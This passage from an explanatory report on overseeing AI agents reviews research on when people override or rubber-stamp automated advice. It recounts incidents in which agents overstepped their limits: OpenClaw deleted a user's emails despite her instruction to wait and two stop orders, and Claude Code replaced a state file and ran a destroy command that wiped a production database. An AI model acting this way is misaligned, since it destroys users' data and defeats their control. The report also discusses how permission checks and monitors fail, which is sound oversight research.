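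How much caution is sensible depends on how many of the later steps will be approved. The step value assumes that none will, so it is a strict test of safety but not always the best way to choose an action. Narayanan and colleagues found this in chess simulations that varied how often the assistant could step in. They compared Stockfish's moves with moves chosen on the assumption that the player would continue alone. For very strong players, rated 2400, the moves chosen on that assumption did better only until the assistant was making about 5 per cent of moves. For weak players, rated 800, they did better even when the assistant made half of the moves. With still more frequent help, Stockfish's moves were better at every rating, because the assistant would make many of the remaining moves.

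### Reading, reversible actions and irreversible actions

An agent's actions also differ in whether anyone can undo them. This is a separate matter from whether they depend on later steps:

| | Useful on its own | Useful only if later steps follow |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Listing late orders for the user | Counting records before a transfer |
| Reversible | Saving a backup | Switching to an incomplete database |
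| Irreversible | Sending a finished email | Deleting the old database before copying its records |

If an agent only reads, a later refusal wastes some time but leaves nothing to repair, unless the data is sensitive, because a disclosure can't be undone. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, classifies agent tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle as well as by what they do, because reading a bank record reveals financial information even though it changes nothing.

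For a reversible action, the loss comes from undoing it and from the damage done in the meantime. Suppose someone can switch the shop back to the old database, at a total loss of 1, whenever the overseer refuses the copy. The loss from the half-finished state is then 1 instead of 20, and the break-even rate falls from 95 to 50 per cent. If the agent has to ask permission to switch back, and the overseer approves that request as often as any other, the break-even rate falls only to 82 per cent. Approving the switch and its possible reversal together would bring the rate back down to 50 per cent.

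Partial approval does not always harm a task that includes an irreversible action. Nobody can take back an email to a customer, but the email still serves its purpose if the overseer refuses every later step. Partial approval does the most harm when an irreversible action depends on a later one, such as when an agent deletes an old database before copying its records.

The form of an action is a poor guide to its consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single mouse click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, and that a shell command may combine many small steps, which makes each mistake more serious.

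Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface, Claude judged 0.8 per cent to be irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one, but they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of task. The 0.8 per cent figure does not measure how often a missing step would do harm, because Anthropic could examine the actions only one at a time and could not reconstruct the sequences they belonged to. For example, switching to a database that a missing step had left incomplete would count as reversible in such data.

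### Agents that stopped too late or continued without a step

Published incidents can show how damage occurs in real software and whether a missing step contributed to it. They cannot be used to estimate how often partial compliance does harm, because few people write about a refusal that had no consequences.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* recounts that she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting messages anyway, and Yue ordered it to stop twice, in different words, before she had to end the program at the computer itself. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a post in which she wrote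 that she had run to the machine "like I was defusing a bomb". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

According to Tom's Hardware, the cause was probably the size of the inbox. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the emails exceeded that limit, the software compressed the earlier conversation, and Yue's instruction to wait seems to have been lost. Nothing in the software enforced the instruction, which existed only in the conversation.

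Yue's problem was that her overrides did not take effect, so this case is not an example of harm from partial compliance. Each deletion was a mistake whatever the agent did next, so its step value was negative and no later step would have made up for it. Stopping the agent halfway was better than letting it finish, and stopping it earlier would have been better still.

An incident from July 2025 is closer to the database example, although the missing step was due to a technical failure rather than a refusal. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records the account of Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. Gupta had asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent planned to create the new folder first and then move the files. The command to create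 the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. This order of steps was safe only if the agent checked that the first had succeeded, just as copying before switching is safe only if the agent notices when the copy is missing.

The most detailed account comes from Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online course platform. He published it as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, called a state file, and Grigorev had left this file on his old computer. Fortune (2026) traces the loss of his database to this small mistake, but several further steps lay between the two:

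1. Terraform found no state file, assumed that nothing existed yet and began to build everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, which it started to do with Amazon's own command-line tools.
4. Meanwhile he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent put it in place of the current one, which he did not notice.
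5. The agent reported that it could not finish the deletion in this way and would use Terraform's destroy command instead. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

The old state file described the real course platform, so the command destroyed the platform, including its database and the automatic backups. One table held over 1.9 million rows. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

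Grigorev's cancellation was reasonable, but it left the work half finished, which neither he nor the agent had planned for, and the worst damage happened while they were trying to repair this. The agent did replan, and in doing so it replaced first the state file and then the method of deletion, both of which Grigorev had taken for granted. The destroy command would have removed only the duplicates if the newer state file had still been in place.

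Grigorev was not necessarily wrong to stop the first command. Letting it finish would have left him with even more duplicates to remove, and the same clean-up could have gone wrong in the same way. His earlier decision to reject Claude's advice to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's probably mattered more. He rejected it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. If he had followed it, a command to destroy the new website's infrastructure would probably have left the course platform intact.

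## Why experts override algorithmic advice and what it costs

Grigorev rejected Claude's advice on infrastructure because a small saving mattered more to him than the added safety. People also override algorithms because they distrust them or have information the algorithm does not use. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet find all three causes in earlier research. A person who overrides good advice out of distrust loses its benefit and gains nothing, while one with better information may improve on the advice. Someone with a different goal may get a result that serves that goal better, even if it scores worse on the algorithm's measure.

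Researchers can rarely tell from a log of overrides why people rejected the algorithm's advice. In laboratory experiments, they can rule out private information and different goals as causes by giving people the same data as the algorithm and paying them for accuracy. In companies and public agencies, they have to infer the cause from which decisions people override and how the overrides affect the results.

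### Losing confidence after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people each played a business school admissions officer. They predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile of their class, from details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

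Before the main task, one group saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results. Another made its own 15 predictions and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to have their bonus for ten more students based on the model's predictions or their own. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

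The model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not. On a five-point scale, people who had seen only the model's predictions rated their confidence in it at about 2.5, compared with 3.0 in the control group. People who had seen only their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's, showed no significant loss of confidence in themselves.

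The model had a much greater advantage in another task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing how the model performed still made them less willing to rely on it. Across all five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain it.

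The participants were visitors to a university laboratory and online workers, not experienced forecasters. They also had to accept or reject the model for all the remaining predictions at once. An overseer who refuses one action in ten rejects only those actions, and she may keep using an agent she no longer fully trusts.

### Letting people adjust the advice

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) then looked for a remedy. They suspected that people dislike being unable to step in when they think an algorithm is wrong. Participants again chose between a model's forecasts and their own, this time for 20 cases, but some could change the model's forecasts within limits.

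| Task | Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average error, compared with no changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' test scores (288 people, laboratory) | None | 32% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 76% | Smaller |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Smaller |
| States' air passengers (1,040 people, online) | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 5 ranks per forecast | 75% | Slightly smaller, possibly by chance |
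| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 77% | About the same |
| Pupils' test scores (816 people, online) | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 71% | Smaller |
| | Up to 5 percentiles per forecast | 71% | Smaller |
| | Up to 2 percentiles per forecast | 68% | Smaller |

People were almost as willing to use the model when they could move its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could move them by up to ten. Those who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by only about five on average.

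The type of limit had little effect on the model's popularity but a larger effect on accuracy. In the airline task, people who could replace half the forecasts did no better on average than people who could not change any, partly because the changes they made were so large.

In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people a method for ten forecasts and then showed them how well they had done. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. They also kept more confidence in the model after it made errors and were more willing to use it again.

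Earlier research reviewed by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they adjust them. Letting people adjust the forecasts therefore makes the advice they accept less accurate, but more people accept it. When only small changes were permitted, the gain from wider acceptance outweighed the loss of accuracy. Such a limit is harder to set for an AI agent's actions. A person can move a forecast by two percentiles, but a command to delete a folder has no slightly smaller version, and changing one character may make it delete a different folder.

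### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice. They asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise their estimates. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged the estimates of earlier participants. They then calculated

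weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

This measure is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it completely. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a score of 0.45. That was the average for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference in predictions of songs' popularity and of romantic attraction. When they asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, those researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

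The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen mistakes also preferred the model or had no clear preference. In a version of the airline task without feedback, 88 per cent of Logg and colleagues' participants chose the model over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgement. An overseer who has worked with an agent for a week has probably seen it make mistakes, which makes her more like the people who lost confidence in the model.

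In a study by Logg and colleagues, experts relied less on advice than other people did. The study asked 301 online workers and 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often, to estimate a man's weight and make forecasts about Tesla's sales, sanctions in response to a cyber attack and Britain's departure from the European Union. The online workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The algorithmic advice was not always good, as it put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12 per cent and a government imposed them two days before the deadline. Across the three forecasts, however, discounting this advice made the professionals less accurate than the online workers who received it. Since the professionals also discounted advice from people, the result suggests overconfidence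 more than distrust of algorithms.

People also follow advice from language models only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among 11 products. Each employee then saw one of two AI-generated recommendations, a cautious one or a riskier one. Of the employees, 81 per cent changed their portfolios, and most of these moved about half as far towards the recommendation as it suggested. Overall, about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

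Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, explain much of the disagreement about algorithm aversion. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy and job interviews.

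Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from consumer research. The average aversion was 0.21, but it depended strongly on context and was weaker in more realistic studies. Only 67 of the results measured what people did rather than their attitudes or intentions.

Remedies for algorithm aversion have a modest effect on average. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.23. They found that changes to the setting worked best, at 0.55, and recommend further tests of measures such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), participants relied more on algorithms labelled as able to learn.

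Algorithm aversion is real, but it is too weak and variable to explain on its own why some professionals override most of the recommendations they receive.

### Knowledge that the algorithm lacks

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose software flagged products for removal from individual stores. The retailer's merchants could override the software. For each product, the retailer randomly assigned stores to a test group or a control group, so the researchers could measure how the merchants' discretion affected profit. Merchants overrode 71.24 per cent of the recommendations, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

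This average includes both gains and losses, because overrides increased profits for products whose sales were still growing and reduced them for mature and declining products. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that merchants have an advantage when the software has little sales history to work with. For an older product, the software has years of data, and a merchant's impression adds little. General distrust of the software would not explain why merchants outperformed it on new products.

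Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 demand forecasts from supply-chain companies, where planners adjusted the figures their software produced. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Downward adjustments were more likely to help than upward ones, which suggests planners were too optimistic about sales.

In the 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, small adjustments did the least harm. The difference probably comes from what people knew. The participants had the same data as the model, so a large change usually added a large error. A planner who makes a large change often has a specific reason, such as a promotion missing from the software's data.

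The clearest evidence that people can recognise bad advice comes from a software fault at a child welfare hotline, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The software displayed the wrong score for some reports, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were more likely to override a recommendation when the score was wrong. If they had just disliked algorithms, they would have overridden right and wrong scores equally often. Staff also had evidence that the software lacked, such as what the caller had told them. Because even the correct scores were only predictions, the study is better evidence that staff noticed faulty advice than that they made the right decision about each family.

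People do not always use their extra knowledge well. Choi and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) on people who combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's. The weight people gave each forecast depended only weakly on which one was better informed.

Experience does not necessarily correct such mistakes. In theoretical work summarised by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) consider a person who learns whether the algorithm was right only if she acts. For example, a doctor who overrules a recommendation to take a biopsy may never learn what it would have found. She can therefore stay wrong about the algorithm's accuracy and keep overruling some of its recommendations indefinitely, even though she reasons correctly from what she sees. An overseer who refuses an agent's action faces a similar problem, because she usually cannot observe what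 the action would have done.

### Different goals and old habits

Experts sometimes override advice that serves the algorithm's objective because that objective leaves out something they care about. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied supermarkets where software proposed what to order and when. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The software did not account for the work of unpacking goods and filling shelves, which the managers had to organise. By the software's measure these overrides were mistakes, but the researchers concluded that the managers' discretion might increase profits. The managers' goals differed from the software's, but they also knew about a real cost that its designers had left out.

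Warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had both better information than the algorithm that instructed them and different goals. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied this algorithm, which chose a box for each order to waste as little space as possible. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Some used a smaller box because they could see that a coat would fold or a cushion would compress, which the algorithm did not consider. Others used a larger one. The researchers suspected that these workers wanted to avoid the effort of fitting everything into a tight box, even though this wasted time and packaging.

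Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which orders workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm's recommended box for those orders in advance. This is a simple form of compliance-aware advice. In a field experiment, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the orders the model had flagged, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, a reduction of about 19 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The tighter box recommended by the old algorithm would have been better if every worker had used it, but recommending a box that workers would accept saved time.

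Avoiding effort can also hurt performance in the long run. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2018 study by Ibanez and colleagues in which doctors reordered their tasks to group similar ones. This spared them the mental effort of switching, but may have made them less productive over time.

Old habits can lead people to override an algorithm even when they share its goal and have no extra information. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommended price cuts and a manager in each country made the final decision. The software had increased revenue by almost 6 per cent in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored it when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010.

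Before the software arrived, managers set prices largely by how long the remaining stock would last, and many continued to do so, although their goal was revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, the probability of an override rose by 2.3 per cent for each additional week the stock was likely to last and by 6.8 per cent for each additional price a manager had to set. Managers had saved work under the old method by merging price categories, which may explain why more decisions led to more overrides. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to leave more decisions to the software when they were busy.

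Zara then had the software show managers the revenue figure it was trying to maximise, but this had no significant effect. When Zara added a reference point for judging whether the figure was good or bad, compliance among franchises rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4 per cent. The recommendations had not changed, which supports the view that managers had been relying on a familiar measure and had no better reason to disagree.

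### Which overrides were worth making

Overrides improved results when people had specific evidence that the algorithm lacked, such as knowing that a promotion was planned or that a coat would fold. They made results worse when people had no more data than the algorithm, or relied on habit or general self-confidence. When people's goals differed from the algorithm's objective, whether overriding helped depended on which costs the researchers counted.

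In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their choices were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made more use of relevant private information and reacted less strongly to striking events. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

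How often people override advice is a poor guide to whether their overrides help. The car parts merchants overrode most recommendations and increased profits on new products, while Alibaba's packers followed almost 95 per cent of their instructions and still lost time. It is more useful to check whether a person's overrides are concentrated where the advice is weak, as they were at the child welfare hotline.

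### Average losses and losses in sequence

None of these field studies demonstrates the failure that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved possible, in which a person who follows part of the advice does worse than she would have done without any. Most of the studies compare overrides with the algorithm's recommendations, not with what people would have done without the algorithm. The car parts retailer earned 5.77 per cent less with its merchants' overrides than it would have earned by following every recommendation, but we cannot tell from that figure whether the merchants would have done better without the software.

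Many of the decisions also have little effect on one another. The box a packer chooses for one order does not change which box is best for the next, so this failure cannot arise in packing.

Zara's clearance pricing is a better candidate for sequential harm. During a clearance sale, managers could lower a price but never raise it. A manager who cut a price too far in the first week limited what the software could recommend for the rest of the sale, which usually lasted 10 to 12 weeks. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured how often and how far managers departed from the recommendations. To find sequential harm, they would also have had to measure whether recommendations that followed an override led to worse results than the managers' old method.

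*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a sequence of decisions, included a comparison without AI, and found wasted benefits but no such harm. In the experiment, 243 people played trading games in groups of three. They exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and each trade changed which trades were possible later. In one game, a language model suggested offers. In another, it commented on offers players had drafted, and in a third it could trade for them. Players decided at each turn whether to use it.

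The largest share of players, 44 per cent, preferred the adviser, and only 19 per cent preferred the version that traded for them. Yet only access to the version that traded for them significantly increased groups' total gains. The model's offers created more value than the players' own in all three games, but players often edited or ignored those offers when they could, and their trades became more like those that people make without AI.

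The players therefore missed much of the benefit the model could have given them, but Zhu and colleagues do not report that they did worse than people without AI. The rules of the game may have protected them, because a player can benefit from a trade as soon as another player accepts it, even if no later trade goes ahead. A stricter test would use a task like the database move and include a group of people who do the whole job themselves.

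## Why supervisors approve actions they should refuse

Overseers can also override an agent too rarely, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, and they distinguish two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from an automated system, as when an overseer approves a harmful command. An *omission error* is failing to respond to a problem because the system gave no warning of it, as when an overseer fails to stop an agent that is doing harm without asking for approval.

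### An automated assistant in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on these errors in 1999. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the instruments were always accurate but that the aid could be wrong.

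The flights contained 100 events. The aid was silent during six of them, and during another six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 with no prompt | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 3.9 wrong prompts followed | – |
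| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the instruments. The aided students followed 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right. By these averages, the aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it worked and reduced them by about 0.5 when it failed. If people behaved the same way at every failure rate, the aid would have stopped improving results overall once it failed on about one event in five.

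Excessive trust does not explain the errors well. The aid was right 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in recommending responses, but the students who used it estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time. They missed many of its failures even though they expected more than there were.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, give attention the central role. They say complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick task competed with the gauges for the students' attention. But if the students had only shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, and Skitka found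 no significant difference. In an interview with Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), she suggested other causes, including that people prefer to save effort, that they work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they may treat the computer as an authority.

### Training and experience

Professionals make similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

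A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent did so. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large.

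The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed recommendations were worse for these doctors than no recommendations. It also had no untrained group, and the course may have given the doctors some protection.

Experience gives some protection too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

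Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a single cause. Organisations tend to respond with more training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. For overseers of agents, the most important causes seem to be fatigue, a low expectation of error, a lack of evidence on the screen, and actions that look helpful.

### Permission requests as alarms

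In research on alarms, compliance has a narrower meaning than the compliance rate θ. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* defines *compliance* as acting when an alarm sounds and *reliance* as taking no action while it is silent. A sensible person's compliance depends on how often the alarm is genuine, and her reliance on how often silence means safety. If a kitchen smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, she has reason to ignore the noise but no reason to worry when it is quiet.

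*On the relation between reliance and compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested whether the two behaviours are separate and found that compliance was fairly stable and unaffected by irrelevant information. In other experiments, false alarms have also made people rely somewhat less on the absence of an alarm.

A permission request works like an alarm, and the overseer complies with it by examining the action before she decides. If an agent asks before every command and one command in 100 is harmful, 99 per cent of its alarms are false, and she has good reason to stop reading them. If the agent asks only about risky commands, each request deserves more attention. But she then also relies on the absence of a request as a sign that a command is safe, and if she misses a harmful command because the agent didn't ask about it, she makes an omission error.

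### Approving a dangerous command

Anthropic tested how well people notice a dangerous request among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permissions. The dangerous command never ran, whatever they answered.

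Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

This decline is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission requests. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the result, because about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session. If testers had stayed as attentive as they were at the start, the overall catch rate would have been about 17 per cent instead of 13.6.

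The decline may also have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

The catch rate was probably lower than it would be in real work, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that a command in a test environment could do no harm. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, which it published when it made the automated reviewer the default. Anthropic does not report the testers' false-alarm rate, so some of the 143 may have refused without recognising the danger.

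Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and anyone with some knowledge of programming who read them should have been suspicious. Most likely, many testers did not read them.

### When checking seems unnecessary

It can be reasonable not to check. Let *w* again be the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check exposes an error, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile if

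*w* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and catches half of all errors, and each error wastes an hour of work. Checking then saves time only if more than one proposal in 60 is wrong. If an error would destroy a 40-hour week's work, checking saves time if more than one proposal in 2,400 is wrong. An overseer who has seen only small errors may therefore get into the habit of approving proposals without checking them, which is reasonable when errors are small, and keep doing so when a proposal could do serious damage.

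She has to estimate *w* from experience. If she starts with no idea how reliable the agent is, she can use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from a run of identical outcomes. After *n* correct proposals and no wrong ones, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that the next one is wrong, which is one in 12 after ten proposals and one in 52 after 50. In the example where an error wastes an hour, she would stop checking after 58 correct proposals, even if she were well rested.

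In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked its work less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, while others realised they had stopped paying attention only after something went wrong.

The researchers then observed 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the Python programming language. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not detect, in the other two. The researchers explained in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Two participants had no usable result for their last task, which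 left 71 attempts with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these attempts, or 39 per cent.

This study helps separate fatigue from a low expectation of error. Rest should make a person less tired without changing how often she expects the agent to err, while a visible error should make her expect more errors without relieving her fatigue. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only one out of 11. A single success may have been enough to lower their suspicion again. But the second group had only six people, and overall, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

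After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half and 51 per cent in the second. Feedback therefore seems to have mattered more than any fatigue from working longer, although practice may also have helped.

### Checks that cannot reveal the error

Even people who expect errors can miss them by checking the wrong thing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

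| Furthest point reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Recognised the defect through a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
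| Fixed the defect in another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In the other nine, the participant had the evidence but misread it or could not correct the code.

One task was to add up a club member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose this error, and a test with a cancelled charge would not have exposed it either. An approved charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. To think of this test, a participant had to ask how refunds might go wrong. Some asked the agent to write the tests instead, which helps only if the person understands what the tests leave out.

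Participants usually seemed unaware that their checks were inadequate. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it, though making the fix accounts for part of the difference. Beginner programmers fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

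These figures depend heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. They also reviewed finished code and could run it as often as they liked, whereas an overseer answering a permission request may see little more than the command. Grigorev's destroy command, for example, would have looked the same with either state file in place.

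Showing supervisors more of what the agent did is one possible remedy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots. They ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In one task, participants used the agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for young visitors and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. People found the record tiring to review because it was long and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

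The researchers then tried shorter summaries. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants identified 39 per cent of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65 per cent. The formats were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because it may show a sensible plan without revealing that the agent carried out one step badly.

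For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list to the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary record for four answers and the new interface for the other four.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
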